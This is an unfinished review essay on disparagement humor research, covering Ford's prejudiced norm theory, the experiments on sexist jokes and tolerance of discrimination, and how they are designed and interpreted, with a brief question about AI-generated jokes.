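# Does mass-produced disparagement humor make audiences more tolerant of prejudice?

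## What disparagement humor is, and what it might change in an audience

Disparagement humor amuses by belittling a person or social group. Sexist and racist jokes are its best-known forms, and it also appears in stand-up comedy, television sketches, cartoons and internet memes. Critics have long held that it creates prejudice, a negative attitude or feeling toward a group or toward someone for belonging to it. Since 2000, Thomas Ford, a social psychologist at Western Carolina University, and other researchers have tested a different claim, that such jokes make already prejudiced people more tolerant of discrimination, the worse treatment of people because of their group. Much of this work concerns jokes about women.

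### The definition and its neighbors

Researchers often cite the definition in Ferguson and Ford's *Disparagement humor* (2008). It covers remarks that amuse, or are meant to amuse, by denigrating an individual, a social group, a political ideology or even a possession. A joke can therefore count even if nobody laughs or the teller doesn't believe it. Research on prejudice deals with humor that targets social groups. Woodzicka and Ford's *A Framework for Thinking about the (not-so-funny) Effects of Sexist Humor* (2010) defines sexist humor as humor that demeans, insults, stereotypes, victimizes or objectifies someone because of gender. A mild joke about women and shopping fits this definition, though few people would call it hostile.

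*When everyone is laughing at anti-Asian meme* (2025), a study of memes and the user comments on them, contrasts hate speech, which attacks a group openly, with disparagement presented as a joke. The two can have the same content, but the joke carries a double message, which Ford described in a 2016 essay for The Conversation. It expresses hostility while conveying that the hostility does not count because the speaker was only joking. This lets a joker say that the listener has no sense of humor, whereas someone who makes a hateful statement in earnest has to defend or withdraw it.

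Political satire mocks the conduct or opinions of people in public life. The 2008 definition includes it, and *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* applies that definition to jokes about politicians. However, a sketch about a minister's incompetence doesn't belittle a social group unless the joke depends on the minister being a woman or a Muslim. In practice, political satire is hard to separate from humor that belittles a group. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (2026), a review of 34 experiments, codes disparaging humor, political humor, satire, parody and self-disparaging humor as separate types, but its two coders had to add a category for mixtures during coding.

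In self-mockery, the teller is the target of the joke. Subversive humor uses a stereotype to mock prejudice. Ford's example is Chris Rock's monologue at the 2016 Academy Awards, which made fun of the film industry for overlooking Black performers.

### Hard cases

Ford's essay in The Conversation first defines disparagement humor widely, as humor that belittles a social group, then a sentence later describes it as jokes that make a punchline of a marginalized group. A joke about how stupid racists are would fit the first definition but not the second. The wide definition is more useful because it allows researchers to test whether the target's standing in society matters, whereas the narrow one limits the subject to jokes about disadvantaged groups. *Downward-punching disparagement humor harms interpersonal impressions and trust* (Betz and DiDonato, 2024) varied the target's standing in two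 studies, with 161 and 331 participants, comparing jokes that "punch down" at a lower-status target with jokes that "punch up". Tellers who punched down seemed less competent and less trustworthy. This finding is about the teller's reputation and doesn't show what happens to the group.

A comedian's joke about himself alone is self-mockery, but if it rests on a supposed trait of his whole group, it is disparagement humor, because the definition doesn't depend on who tells the joke. Thai, Borgella and Sanchez (2019), whose paper Betz and DiDonato cite, reported that audiences receive such jokes better when the teller belongs to the group. That doesn't show the jokes are harmless, because some of the people laughing may dislike the group and welcome the permission to laugh at it. The comedian Dave Chappelle described something close to this in a 2006 interview. He had played a pixie in blackface,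 meaning to ridicule a stereotype, and a white person on the set laughed in a way that felt to him like laughing at him rather than with him.

The same material can also work in opposite ways on two listeners. In the 1970s researchers studied viewers of *All in the Family*, an American comedy series about a bigot, Archie Bunker. According to The Conversation, viewers low in prejudice saw Bunker as the butt of the joke, while viewers high in prejudice enjoyed the series for mocking the people he insulted. Neither reading seems to be a mistake, so it is sensible to choose jokes for a study by their content and measure separately how each listener interprets them.

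### Four outcomes that often run together

People who say that a joke "normalizes" prejudice can mean that it leads listeners to adopt the prejudice, to believe that others accept it, to tolerate discrimination, or to discriminate themselves. For example, a man who hears sexist jokes at lunch may think no worse of women than before but still conclude that his colleagues would tolerate a patronizing remark. He could conclude this without becoming more willing to tolerate such a remark himself or to make one.

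Most researchers in this field measure prejudice against women with the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a questionnaire Peter Glick and Susan Fiske published in 1996. Half of its 22 statements measure hostile sexism, which is open antagonism toward women, such as "Women are too easily offended." The other half measure benevolent sexism, a patronizing, outwardly positive view of women as weak and in need of protection, such as "Women should be cherished and protected by men." In *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997), Glick and Fiske stress that benevolent attitudes are positive from the sexist's own point of view. In the version on UC San Diego's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)* page, respondents rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Researchers reverse the scores of statements worded in the opposite direction, then take the average. They can give the questionnaire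 before the jokes, to find out who was already prejudiced, or afterwards, to see whether the jokes changed people's answers. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) gave the benevolent half afterwards.

The perceived norm is what a person believes others in the situation would approve or condemn. In a 2008 experiment by Ford and three colleagues, which Woodzicka and Ford summarize, participants cut the budgets of student organizations, including a women's organization. The researchers also measured how much participants thought others around them would approve of cutting the women's organization's budget. A participant could believe that everyone would approve of the cut and still be appalled by it.

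Tolerance of discrimination is how acceptable a person finds a discriminatory act. In *Effects of Sexist Humor on Tolerance of Sexist Events* (2000), Ford had participants read about a male supervisor who expects little of a new female employee and addresses her by a pet name, and then rate how offensive his behavior was. In *Effects of exposure to sexist humor on perceptions of normative tolerance* (2001), Ford, Wentzel and Lorion asked men to imagine that they had behaved like the supervisor and to report how bad they would feel about themselves. Less guilt or shame counts as more tolerance.

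The researchers used money to measure discrimination. In the budget task, a participant discriminates if he cuts more from the women's organization than from the four others. In a companion experiment, whose abstract was reprinted in Discover's *NCBI ROFL* column, participants stated how much they were willing to donate to a women's organization. These are mild acts, and a small donation can have innocent reasons, such as having little money. Comparing randomly formed groups accounts for this, since such reasons should be about equally common in each group.

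Even when a study distinguishes the four, a single questionnaire given after the jokes cannot show whether a man who agrees with a sexist statement has changed his mind or already agreed and now feels free to say so. Researchers call the second possibility the release of prejudice.

### The basic experiment

Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues (2013), in *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism*, used what has become the standard design. They recruited 80 American men through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each 20 cents. The men first filled in the hostile sexism items under the title "Social Attitudes Survey". Then, in a task presented as unrelated, they imagined working at a local newspaper and read a conversation among their colleagues. Each man read one of three versions, assigned at random: five jokes, four of them sexist; five jokes with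 no sexist content; or serious remarks, four of them sexist. Finally, the men rated five statements, such as "In general, relations between men and women are fair", from 1 to 7. The average rating measures how far a man accepts current relations between the sexes, which is broader than tolerance of one supervisor's behavior.

Random assignment makes the three groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. Their average hostile sexism scores were 3.55, 3.68 and 3.65 on a six-point version of the scale, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to what they read. The neutral jokes rule out the possibility that any joking makes people less guarded. The serious remarks rule out the possibility that a reminder of sexist ideas is enough to bring out sexist answers, since the remarks should then work as well as the jokes. In one joke, a woman about to die asks a man to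 make her feel like a woman, and he hands her his clothes to fold. The matching remark is that a woman's place is in the home and that laundry is her job. In pretests, raters found the sexist jokes and the remarks equally sexist, and the two sets of jokes equally funny.

The serious remarks match the jokes only loosely. For example, a joke about a woman leaving the kitchen is paired with a complaint that wives become less attractive and nag more. The men in the serious condition also got a note saying that the remarks reflected the speakers' real beliefs, and the colleagues laughed only in the joke conditions. The remarks and the jokes therefore differ in humor, laughter and apparent sincerity all at once. Comparing neutral with sexist jokes isolates the effect of sexism better, provided that the two sets are equally offensive in other ways. Weber and colleagues checked this in a pilot study,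 in which 38 people rated one comedy clip far more sexist than another (4.76 against 1.47 on a seven-point scale) but only slightly more offensive (4.61 against 4.30). They had no serious condition, so they could not isolate the effect of the humor.

### The interaction effect

The claim under test is that jokes affect prejudiced listeners differently from others. Statisticians call this an interaction effect: the size or direction of one variable's effect depends on another variable. A regression equation expresses it:

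Y = b0 + b1P + b2J + b3(P × J)

In the equation Y = b0 + b1P + b2J + b3PJ, Y is tolerance of discrimination, P is prejudice measured before the jokes, and J is 0 for listeners who heard neutral jokes and 1 for those who heard disparaging ones. Tolerance is b0 + b1P after neutral jokes. Disparaging jokes change it by b2 + b3P, so b3 is the amount by which their effect grows with each additional point of prejudice.

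As a made-up example, let P run from 0 to 5, with b0 = 2, b1 = 0.2, b2 = −0.3 and b3 = 0.3.

| Invented example | Neutral jokes | Disparaging jokes | Effect of the jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener with P = 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Listener with P = 4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | +0.9 |

The jokes' effect rises by 0.9 over three points of prejudice, so b3 is 0.3 per point. The negative b2 is the effect on someone who scores exactly zero, so it does not mean that the jokes reduce tolerance in general. The rise in average tolerance depends on who is in the audience. It is 0.45 with five listeners of each kind, and 0.09 with nine mild listeners and one prejudiced one. A study that compared only averages could easily miss the effect.

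The real experiment shows the same thing. Average acceptance of current gender relations was almost the same after the sexist jokes (4.05) as after the neutral ones (4.08). But Ford and colleagues found that hostile sexism was strongly related to acceptance after the sexist jokes. The standardized slope was .66, meaning that a man one standard deviation higher in hostile sexism scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher in acceptance. The slope was .08 after the neutral jokes and −.01 after the serious remarks. The contrast between the two joke conditions is somewhat exaggerated because hostile sexism happened to vary almost twice as much among the men who read sexist jokes as among those who read neutral ones, and more variation tends to produce a higher standardized slope. In raw points, the two slopes are roughly 0.5 and 0.1, which is still a clear gap.

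If the averages match and the slopes differ, the lines for sexist and neutral jokes must cross. The published means and slopes imply that men one standard deviation above the average in hostile sexism scored about 4.5 after sexist jokes and 4.2 after neutral ones, while men one standard deviation below it scored about 3.7 and 4.0. So the less sexist men may have moved the other way, perhaps because the jokes put them on their guard. Ford and colleagues tested the slopes but not these gaps, which are rough estimates based on about 27 men in each condition. Hostile sexism was also not randomly assigned, so something correlated with it, such as age or politics, could account for part of the pattern.

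These men read four sexist jokes once, in an imagined newsroom, and answered right away. Outside the laboratory, people encounter such jokes repeatedly, among friends or strangers, and AI systems can now write them in any quantity and tailor them to the reader. Do the jokes change what people tolerate, in whom, and for how long? Would mass production by AI change the answer by itself?

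## Whether hearing such jokes makes people more prejudiced

In a 1972 book chapter, William Martineau turned the old belief that disparaging jokes create or strengthen prejudice into a testable hypothesis. His model, described in Thomae and Pina's *Sexist humor and social identity* (2015), includes who tells a joke, who hears it, whom it targets, and where each of them stands in society. Martineau expected that when members of a group joke among themselves about outsiders, the jokes would raise the group's morale and cohesion and create or increase hostility toward the outsiders.

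A joke "introduces" hostility if it makes a listener dislike a group he had nothing against, and "fosters" hostility if it makes him dislike a group more than he already did. In both cases the joke changes what the listener feels, which is a stronger claim than saying it changes what he is willing to show.

### Experiments on listeners

Some early experiments seemed to support Martineau. Richardson (2015), in *The Effect of Sexist Humor on Women's Social Influence*, describes one that Ford published in 1997. One group of White participants watched five television comedy skits that showed Black people as poor, uneducated and violent, while another watched five skits without stereotypes. Both groups then read about a college student accused of assault. When the student was named Tyrone, which Ford chose to suggest that he was Black, the group that had watched the stereotyped skits rated him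 guiltier than the other group did.

The skits may have produced this result without changing anyone's attitudes, by bringing to mind a familiar stereotype that participants then applied to the next person they read about. Psychologists call this effect priming. Ford also had no group that encountered the same stereotypes in a serious form, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the humor contributed anything.

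James Olson, Gregory Maio and Karen Hobden published three experiments in 1999 that dealt with these problems. They measured stereotypes (beliefs about what members of a group are like) and, in the later experiments, also attitudes (how favorably participants felt toward the group). Richardson describes all three experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, two groups of women each read 15 cartoons. In one group's set, seven cartoons belittled men, five of them by showing men as lazy or incompetent at home. The other group's cartoons were all harmless and covered domestic subjects such as washing dishes. All the women then read about a man named Larry, whose behavior could be seen as lazy or hostile, and rated him on 16 traits. Next, a computer timed how quickly they confirmed or denied that certain traits fit men or women, since a fast answer suggests that a stereotype comes readily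 to mind. Finally, the women rated how strongly the traits described each sex. The disparaging cartoons had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures.

In the second experiment, Olson and his colleagues strengthened the treatment by showing women in the disparaging condition only disparaging cartoons. They also added a group that read serious disparaging statements about men and another that read nothing. They again found no effect on the women's stereotypes of men, but women who had read the disparaging cartoons expressed less favorable attitudes toward men. This was the experiment's only significant finding. In the third experiment, they repeated the procedure with cartoons about lawyers, and attitudes toward lawyers did not become less favorable.

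With so many measures, one significant result that doesn't recur may well be due to chance, although women's feelings about men could also be easier to change than people's feelings about lawyers. The timed answers make the null results somewhat more convincing, because participants can hide a new dislike on a rating scale but have less control over how fast a stereotype comes to mind.

The choice of targets is a more serious weakness. In Janes and Olson's *Is It You or Is It Me?*, Olson himself acknowledges that the jokes targeted people of relatively high status and that jokes about marginalized groups might have stronger effects. The researchers also didn't measure how prejudiced each participant was beforehand, so they could have missed an effect on a minority of participants who were already hostile to the targets.

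Ford, Wentzel and Lorion's 2001 experiment, in which men imagined behaving like a sexist supervisor, addressed both weaknesses. Its jokes were about women, and the researchers measured the men's hostile sexism. According to Richardson, even men high in hostile sexism did not report more negative stereotypes of women after sexist jokes than after neutral jokes or serious sexist statements. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that jokes make prejudiced people more prejudiced, though it concerns beliefs about women more than feelings toward them.

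*Disparagement humor and anti-obesity attitudes* reports two studies of humor about another group that many people look down on. One used jokes about obesity, and the other, with 146 participants, used film and television clips that made fun of obese characters. Attitudes did not differ between the groups of participants afterwards in either study. The paper's explanation is that brief exposure may be too weak to shift attitudes. The same caution applies to every experiment described so far, because each tested only one sitting.

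### Telling a joke may have a different effect

People who tell disparaging jokes may be more affected than people who hear them. In *Telling Jokes That Disparage Social Groups*, Maio, Olson and Bush (1997) had participants recite either jokes that disparaged Newfoundlanders, a relatively disadvantaged group in Canada, or jokes that disparaged nobody. Those who recited the disparaging jokes afterwards reported more negative stereotypes of Newfoundlanders, but their attitudes toward Newfoundlanders did not change. So even telling the jokes did not make these participants more prejudiced, if prejudice means a negative attitude or feeling rather than a negative belief.

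Janes and Olson give two possible explanations, cognitive dissonance and self-perception. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's own opinions. Someone who thinks well of Newfoundlanders and has just mocked them can reduce the discomfort by thinking less of them. In self-perception, a person with no firm opinion of Newfoundlanders notices that he has just mocked them and concludes, without any discomfort, that he must not think much of them.

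Both explanations would apply equally well to someone who had recited a serious insult, so neither depends on humor. The experiment had no group reciting serious insults, so it can't show whether the humor mattered. The explanations also don't obviously apply to listeners, who have done nothing they need to explain to themselves, unless laughing counts.

In *Disparagement humor and prejudice*, Ford, Richardson and Petit (2015) review this research as a test of Martineau's hypothesis, and they too distinguish tellers from listeners. They conclude that initiating disparagement humor might foster prejudice in the teller, but through processes that are not specific to humor. Hearing it does not appear to make people more negative toward the target. In their terms, the jokes release existing prejudice rather than initiate it.

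Ford has a stake in this conclusion, because he helped develop the theory that jokes release prejudice. But many of the null results come from Olson's group, whose experiments could just as easily have supported Martineau. The evidence that jokes do not initiate prejudice also consists largely of null results, which can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one.

### Contrary results from television comedy

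The main evidence on the other side came after the review. Wright, Defrancesco and colleagues (2018), in *Boy's Club*, randomly assigned 1,559 college students to watch sexist humor, non-sexist humor or no videos. Those who watched the sexist humor then scored higher on every measure of sexism and of femininity ideology, meaning beliefs about how women ought to behave. The sample is large, and the jokes target a group with a long history of unequal treatment.

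An earlier study from the same laboratory had the opposite result. *The Effect of Misogynistic Humor on the Perception of Women* (Vashist, 2015), an undergraduate thesis that Wright supervised, compared 561 students who watched three sexist clips from *The Big Bang Theory*, *Family Guy* and *How I Met Your Mother* with 535 who did not. Vashist found no significant difference between the groups on any outcome, including hostile and benevolent sexism, modern sexism (such as denying that women still face discrimination) and several beliefs about femininity.

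Vashist also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so the two samples may overlap. If they do, the results could differ because the researchers compared different groups or used different methods to compare them. Otherwise, two large student samples from one university produced conflicting results on almost the same question. Vashist suggests that isolated clips have little effect on viewers who don't know the show and aren't with friends who approve of it. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why short exposure to sexist humor made a difference in the 2018 experiment.

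Even if the 2018 result is correct, it doesn't show whether the humor created prejudice or released prejudice the students already had, because they answered questions only after the clips. The higher average also doesn't show whether most students changed a little or a few changed a lot. Wright and her colleagues described their participants as "primed" with sexist humor, which suggests a temporary change in what came to mind more than a lasting change of view.

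### A preregistered test

The experiment by Weber and colleagues, published online in December 2025, tests a single exposure more carefully. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and their rules for excluding participants before seeing the results. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the answer they hoped for.

The analysis included 384 people, 154 women and 230 men, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each person watched one of two clips from the same stand-up special by the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. In the sexist clip (76 seconds), Jeselnik treats women as oversensitive and jokes about disbelieving a girlfriend who says she was raped. In the other clip (82 seconds), he jokes about babies on airplanes and the attacks of September 11, 2001. As in the pilot study, participants rated the first clip much more sexist (3.39 against 1.80 on a five-point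 scale) but about as inappropriate as the second. They also found the clips about equally funny.

Weber and colleagues predicted that the sexist clip would increase benevolent sexism in both men and women. They reasoned that jokes about rape might reinforce the idea that women are weak and need protection, and that milder sexism might seem acceptable after open sexism. They found no significant difference between people who watched the sexist clip and those who didn't (F = 0.01, p = .936). If the clip had no effect, about 94 percent of such experiments would still produce a difference at least this large. Men scored higher than women on benevolent sexism whichever clip they had watched.

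The experiment did find a small effect on ambition. After the sexist clip, women were less interested than men in taking a leadership role, a gap that did not appear after the other clip.

Weber and colleagues say this result is not strong evidence for or against prejudiced norm theory, Ford and Ferguson's 2004 account of how jokes release prejudice, although it appears to contradict the theory. They point out that they measured only benevolent sexism. The clip was openly hostile, and a measure of hostile sexism might have detected an effect that the benevolent scale missed. A rise in benevolent sexism would also have been hard to interpret, because a viewer disgusted by a joke about rape might agree more strongly that men should protect women.

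Weber and her colleagues also didn't measure participants' sexism before showing the clips, so they couldn't test for the interaction effect that the theory predicts. They could compare only averages and differences between men and women. Gender is a poor substitute for that measure, since many men score low on sexism and some women score high.

The experiment is a better test of Martineau's hypothesis than of Ford's. If sexist jokes generally made listeners more sexist, average sexism should have risen, but average benevolent sexism did not. This is only modest evidence against Martineau's hypothesis, because one minute of comedy is a weak treatment and he had hostility in mind rather than benevolent sexism.

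### Creating prejudice and releasing it

The experiments give little reason to believe that hearing a few disparaging jokes turns an unprejudiced person into a prejudiced one. There is weaker evidence against the idea that such jokes strengthen existing prejudice, because few of these researchers looked separately at people who were already prejudiced. Ford himself leaves that possibility open. In his essay for The Conversation, he writes that treating a disparaging joke as "just a joke" trivializes the mistreatment of the group and so adds to the prejudice of people who already have it.

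In the newsroom experiment by Ford and colleagues, the jokes may have strengthened the men's prejudice or only released prejudice they already had. Researchers could find out which by questioning the same men again in a setting where sexist remarks are clearly unwelcome. Prejudice that the jokes had only released should disappear from the men's answers, but if their views had changed, their answers should still be more sexist than before the jokes, at least if the second questionnaire were private.

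The distinction also affects how to predict the harm from a large supply of jokes. If hearing jokes created prejudice, every additional listener would add to the risk, including those who had never thought badly of the target. If jokes only release prejudice, the harm depends on how many listeners are already prejudiced and how much they would otherwise hold back. A million jokes shown to people with no hostility toward women might then do less damage than a few told in an office where several men already resent their female colleagues. Release can still do serious harm, since a supervisor who belittles a woman hurts her even if he already had a low opinion of women.

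## How a joke can signal that discrimination is acceptable

A joke can release a prejudice only if the listener was holding it back. Prejudiced norm theory, the main account of how this happens, therefore depends on an explanation of why prejudiced people restrain themselves.

### Prejudice that people hold back

In 2003 the psychologists Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman proposed that people suppress their prejudices until they find something that justifies expressing them. Their own standards or religious beliefs may restrain them, or they may fear that others will disapprove. Ford wrote in The Conversation that prejudiced people usually conceal what they think because they fear criticism. A justification, which Crandall and Eshleman called a "releaser", lets people express the prejudice without feeling guilty or expecting punishment.

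Someone who avoids sexist behavior because it violates his own standards (an internal motive) will keep avoiding it whatever others think, but someone who avoids it only because others would object (an external motive) may stop once he believes they wouldn't. Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine developed questionnaires that measure the two motives separately, and found that people high in racial prejudice had weaker internal motives and stronger external ones. Ford and a colleague found the same for hostile sexism. According to Woodzicka and Ford, people high in benevolent sexism did not have weaker internal motives than others, which is one reason researchers expect jokes to release hostile sexism in particular.

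The newsroom experiment by Ford and colleagues poses a problem for this account. Before reading anything, the men rated blunt statements, such as that women seek power by controlling men. Their average rating was slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so many were willing to admit some hostility. Yet Ford and colleagues suggest that, minutes later, sexist men who had not read sexist jokes hid the much milder belief that relations between men and women are fair.

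The men may have felt freer in the first questionnaire because they answered the second while imagining themselves among colleagues. But Ford and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was holding back, and they acknowledge that the experiment didn't address the process behind its result.

### The theory in four steps

Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, proposed prejudiced norm theory to explain how jokes could remove this restraint. In the version that Ford and colleagues used in 2013, the theory has four propositions:

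1. A joke invites listeners into a humor mindset, a playful, uncritical way of taking a message. If the joke belittles a group, it also implies that people here can treat discrimination against that group lightly.
2. This becomes a shared understanding only if the listener goes along with the joke. A listener who takes it seriously or objects to it rejects the implied message.
3. Listeners who are prejudiced against the group go along more readily.
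4. They are therefore more likely to perceive a norm of tolerance in the situation, and they use it to guide their own reactions to members of the group.

For example, a man who resents women might laugh as his colleagues exchange sexist jokes, and conclude that nobody in the office gets upset about such things. Another colleague might find the jokes offensive. The jokes don't change either man's opinion of women, but when a supervisor then calls a new female employee by a pet name, the first man judges the supervisor by the relaxed standard he inferred from the jokes, while the second applies the usual one.

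Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which are about what others approve of, from descriptive norms, which are beliefs about what others usually do. The man in the example only has to expect that his colleagues won't mind if someone treats women badly, even if he doesn't think they do so themselves.

### Separating the humor from the insult

In the first of three experiments in *Effects of Sexist Humor on Tolerance of Sexist Events*, Ford gave sexist jokes, serious sexist statements or neutral jokes to men and women who scored either high or low in hostile sexism. They then judged a supervisor's sexist behavior. Participants high in hostile sexism tolerated his behavior more after reading the sexist jokes than after reading either the statements or the neutral jokes, but those low in hostile sexism did not.

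As in the newsroom experiment, the serious statements were included to test for priming. They did not make participants more tolerant, so the insult alone does not seem to increase tolerance.

The comparison with neutral jokes is just as necessary. If Ford had compared only sexist jokes and sexist statements, the difference could have arisen because the statements made people less tolerant. Ford and Ferguson think statements could have this effect, since an openly sexist remark may remind listeners that sexism is wrong. But participants high in hostile sexism were also more tolerant after sexist jokes than after neutral ones, so a reaction against the statements cannot fully explain the difference.

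Belittling a group without humor can also do harm. In experiments by Jeff Greenberg and his colleagues, White participants who overheard someone use an ethnic slur rated a Black person more negatively, and one of these experiments found a stronger effect among people high in prejudice. Ford and Ferguson argue that slurs work differently from jokes, bringing stereotypes to mind without suggesting that everyone present tolerates discrimination. They point out that participants were often angry with the person who used the slur.

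### Taking a joke as a joke

Much of the evidence for a humor mindset comes from older research on what people find funny. In 1967 Harry Gollob and Jacob Levine asked people to rate aggressive and neutral cartoons, then showed them the same cartoons ten days later with instructions to focus on the content. At first, people found the aggressive cartoons slightly funnier than the neutral ones, but the second time they found them significantly less funny. Repetition doesn't easily explain why the aggressive cartoons' ratings fell more, though it could have made all the cartoons less amusing.

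In a 1980 experiment by Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant, a woman working with the researchers spilled hot tea on herself. Participants who resented her were more amused than those who did not. They were also significantly more amused if a jack-in-the-box popped open and caused the accident. The toy apparently signaled that they could treat her mishap as comedy.

These experiments measured amusement, but people can be amused without suspending judgment. They can laugh at a woman who spills her tea and still think she needs help. The experiments also didn't involve social groups. A 1992 study by Brenda Bill and Peter Naus is more relevant. It found that men who saw incidents of sex discrimination as humorous also considered them harmless and acceptable. However, men who already thought such incidents harmless may have found them easier to laugh at.

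Ford and Ferguson also measured the mindset directly. Men read jokes or serious statements that a group of students had exchanged, then rated how light-heartedly or critically they had taken the conversation. Men high in hostile sexism took the sexist jokes less seriously than the sexist statements (β = −.47, p < .05). People normally take jokes less seriously than earnest remarks, so this result is unsurprising. The theory depends on the less obvious claim that the light-hearted attitude carries over from the joke to a later act of discrimination.

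Robyn Mallett, Ford and Woodzicka reported in 2016 that humor makes a remark look less sexist and makes people less likely to challenge it. This could help a joke signal tolerance, because a prejudiced listener may think that people who don't object consent. But this effect differs from the one in the theory, because a person who doesn't recognize a remark as sexist has not concluded that sexism is acceptable. He might still condemn the supervisor if he saw the supervisor's behavior as sexist.

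How offensive people find a joke also depends on which prejudice it expresses. In *It's just a (sexist) joke* (2015), participants rated racist jokes and statements as more offensive, and more worth confronting, than sexist ones.

### When the listener refuses the joke

In his second experiment in 2000, Ford tried to keep some participants out of the humor mindset by telling them to focus on the content or underlying message of the jokes they were about to read. The others got no instructions. Participants read either sexist or neutral jokes, then judged the supervisor's behavior. Without instructions, men and women high in hostile sexism tolerated the behavior more after reading sexist jokes. When told to focus on the message, they tolerated it no more than people who had read neutral jokes.

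Ford and Ferguson write that the instructions "nullified" the effect, but Ford and colleagues later wrote only that the effect was "attenuated". The weaker word is safer, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that no effect remained. Woodzicka and Ford also report in their review that participants in the critical mindset found the jokes funnier "as expected", which is probably a slip, since the theory predicts the opposite.

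The experiment gives a second reason to doubt that priming explains the results. Participants with and without instructions read the same jokes, which should have brought the same sexist ideas to mind in both groups.

However, the instructions may have changed more than participants' mindset. A researcher who asks people to think about the message of a sexist joke may seem to disapprove of it, so participants could have judged the supervisor more harshly because they thought the researcher expected it. That would fit the idea that sexist people follow perceived norms, but it wouldn't show that a joke affects them only when they are in a humor mindset. Ford could have reduced this problem by giving participants a serious task unrelated to sexism, such as analyzing how each joke was constructed.

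In his third experiment, Ford varied who told the jokes. Participants high in hostile sexism became more tolerant when the tellers were women or when he didn't reveal their sex, but not when the tellers were men. Ford and Ferguson argue that listeners take a joke seriously when an outsider mocks a group, because they suspect malice. Ford had also found in 1999 that people high in hostile sexism were more offended when men told sexist jokes than when women told the same ones.

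This finding limits how far the experiments apply to everyday life, where many people would picture men telling sexist jokes to each other. Later experiments by Ford's group found the effect again with tellers of both sexes, so it doesn't depend on every teller being a woman. But women told three of the four sexist jokes in the newsroom experiment, so its results may not apply to men joking among themselves.

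Ford and Ferguson also expect very harsh jokes to have less effect. In earlier research, people were less amused when someone they disliked suffered an extreme misfortune than a milder one. They infer that even prejudiced listeners may refuse to take extreme disparagement lightly. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can explain any failed experiment by saying the jokes were too cruel.

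Researchers can guard against this by measuring how each listener took the jokes. Kathryn Ryan and Jeanne Kanjorski did so in 1998 and found that men were more accepting of rape myths (false beliefs that excuse rape) after sexist jokes only if they found the jokes amusing and inoffensive. But Ryan and Kanjorski couldn't randomly assign men to be amused, so the men who were amused may already have been more accepting of the myths.

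### Why prejudiced listeners go along more readily

There is good evidence that sexist people enjoy sexist jokes more than others do. Dara Greenwood and Linda Isbell found in 2002 that men and women high in hostile sexism were more amused and less offended by "dumb blonde" jokes. In a 2004 study, men high in hostile sexism enjoyed sexist jokes more and said they were more likely to repeat them. When Ford reanalyzed data from his third experiment, he found that participants low in hostile sexism were more offended by sexist jokes than by neutral ones, while those high in hostile sexism were not.

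In the comedy experiment by Weber and colleagues, the pattern was weaker for benevolent sexism. Participants who scored higher on it found the sexist clip somewhat funnier than lower scorers did (r = .20, p = .006), but not the other clip (r = −.01, p = .889). The relationship may also differ between the sexes, since women high in benevolent sexism tend to find sexist jokes less amusing than other women do, according to Woodzicka and Ford.

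Enjoyment doesn't show that prejudiced listeners have stopped thinking critically. A simpler explanation is Zillmann and Joanne Cantor's disposition theory, in which people find a joke funnier the more they dislike its target. A sexist man may also laugh because he seriously agrees with the joke. Prejudiced viewers of *All in the Family* enjoyed Archie Bunker for "telling it like it is", which sounds more like agreement than playfulness.

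If a sexist man laughs at a joke because he agrees with it, the joke could still affect what he tolerates. He might take it as a sign that others share his opinion and conclude that they would tolerate discrimination, without entering a humor mindset. Ford's experiment with instructions gives some evidence against this explanation, because focusing on a message he agrees with should not make him less tolerant. But that argument fails if participants took the instructions as a sign of the researcher's disapproval.

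Some people also believe that jokes in general are harmless, which would make it easier to go along with any of them. Gordon Hodson and colleagues studied this in 2010 as "cavalier humor beliefs", and the usual example is "a joke is just a joke". In *No Laughing Matter*, Kalunda, Komlatse and Rudski (2025) found that, among students at a mostly White institution, acceptance of hierarchy between groups affected how they experienced prejudicial humor, and that cavalier humor beliefs generally accounted for the relationship. A student who thinks some groups belong above others may therefore use the belief that jokes are harmless as a reason not to examine a joke about a lower-ranking group.

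The belief that jokes are harmless lasts longer than a humor mindset, which begins with a particular joke. A person can hold it without disliking the group in the joke, so it isn't clear whether they would perceive a norm of tolerance for discrimination or just think the joke had no bearing on how people should behave. People may also adopt the belief after they come to enjoy disparaging jokes, since they then have a motive to decide that jokes are harmless.

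### From the perceived norm to behavior

Ford, Wentzel and Lorion (2001) asked men to imagine behaving like the supervisor, to test whether sexist men perceive a norm and follow it. Men high in hostile sexism expected to feel less guilt and shame about this behavior after reading sexist jokes than after reading serious sexist statements or neutral jokes. After the sexist jokes, they also thought the other participants would be more tolerant of the supervisor's remarks, but men low in hostile sexism did not. The jokes' effect on guilt and shame disappeared when the researchers statistically controlled for the perceived norm.

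In 2008, Ford, Christie Boxer, Jacob Armstrong and Jessica Edel published two experiments that examined decisions about money rather than feelings. A university press release on Newswise describes both. In one, men imagined belonging to a work group and read sexist jokes, comparable serious statements or neutral jokes. Men high in sexism were less willing to donate to a women's organization after the sexist jokes, but not after the statements or the neutral jokes.

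In the budget experiment, men watched comedy clips before dividing cuts among the student organizations. For one group, four of the five clips showed women in stereotypical or demeaning roles, while the other group saw only non-sexist comedy. According to Woodzicka and Ford, hostile sexism predicted only after the sexist clips how much the men cut from the women's organization relative to the others. Men high in hostile sexism were more likely to believe that others would approve of these cuts, and this belief statistically accounted for the link between their sexism and the cuts.

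These experiments support different parts of the theory. The donation experiment included serious statements, so its result is evidence that the humor mattered. The budget experiment compared only sexist and neutral comedy, so serious films that demeaned women might have led to the same cuts. But only the budget experiment linked its result to a perceived norm. Ford's group later reported similar effects of jokes about Muslims and gay people.

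### Does the perceived norm cause the response?

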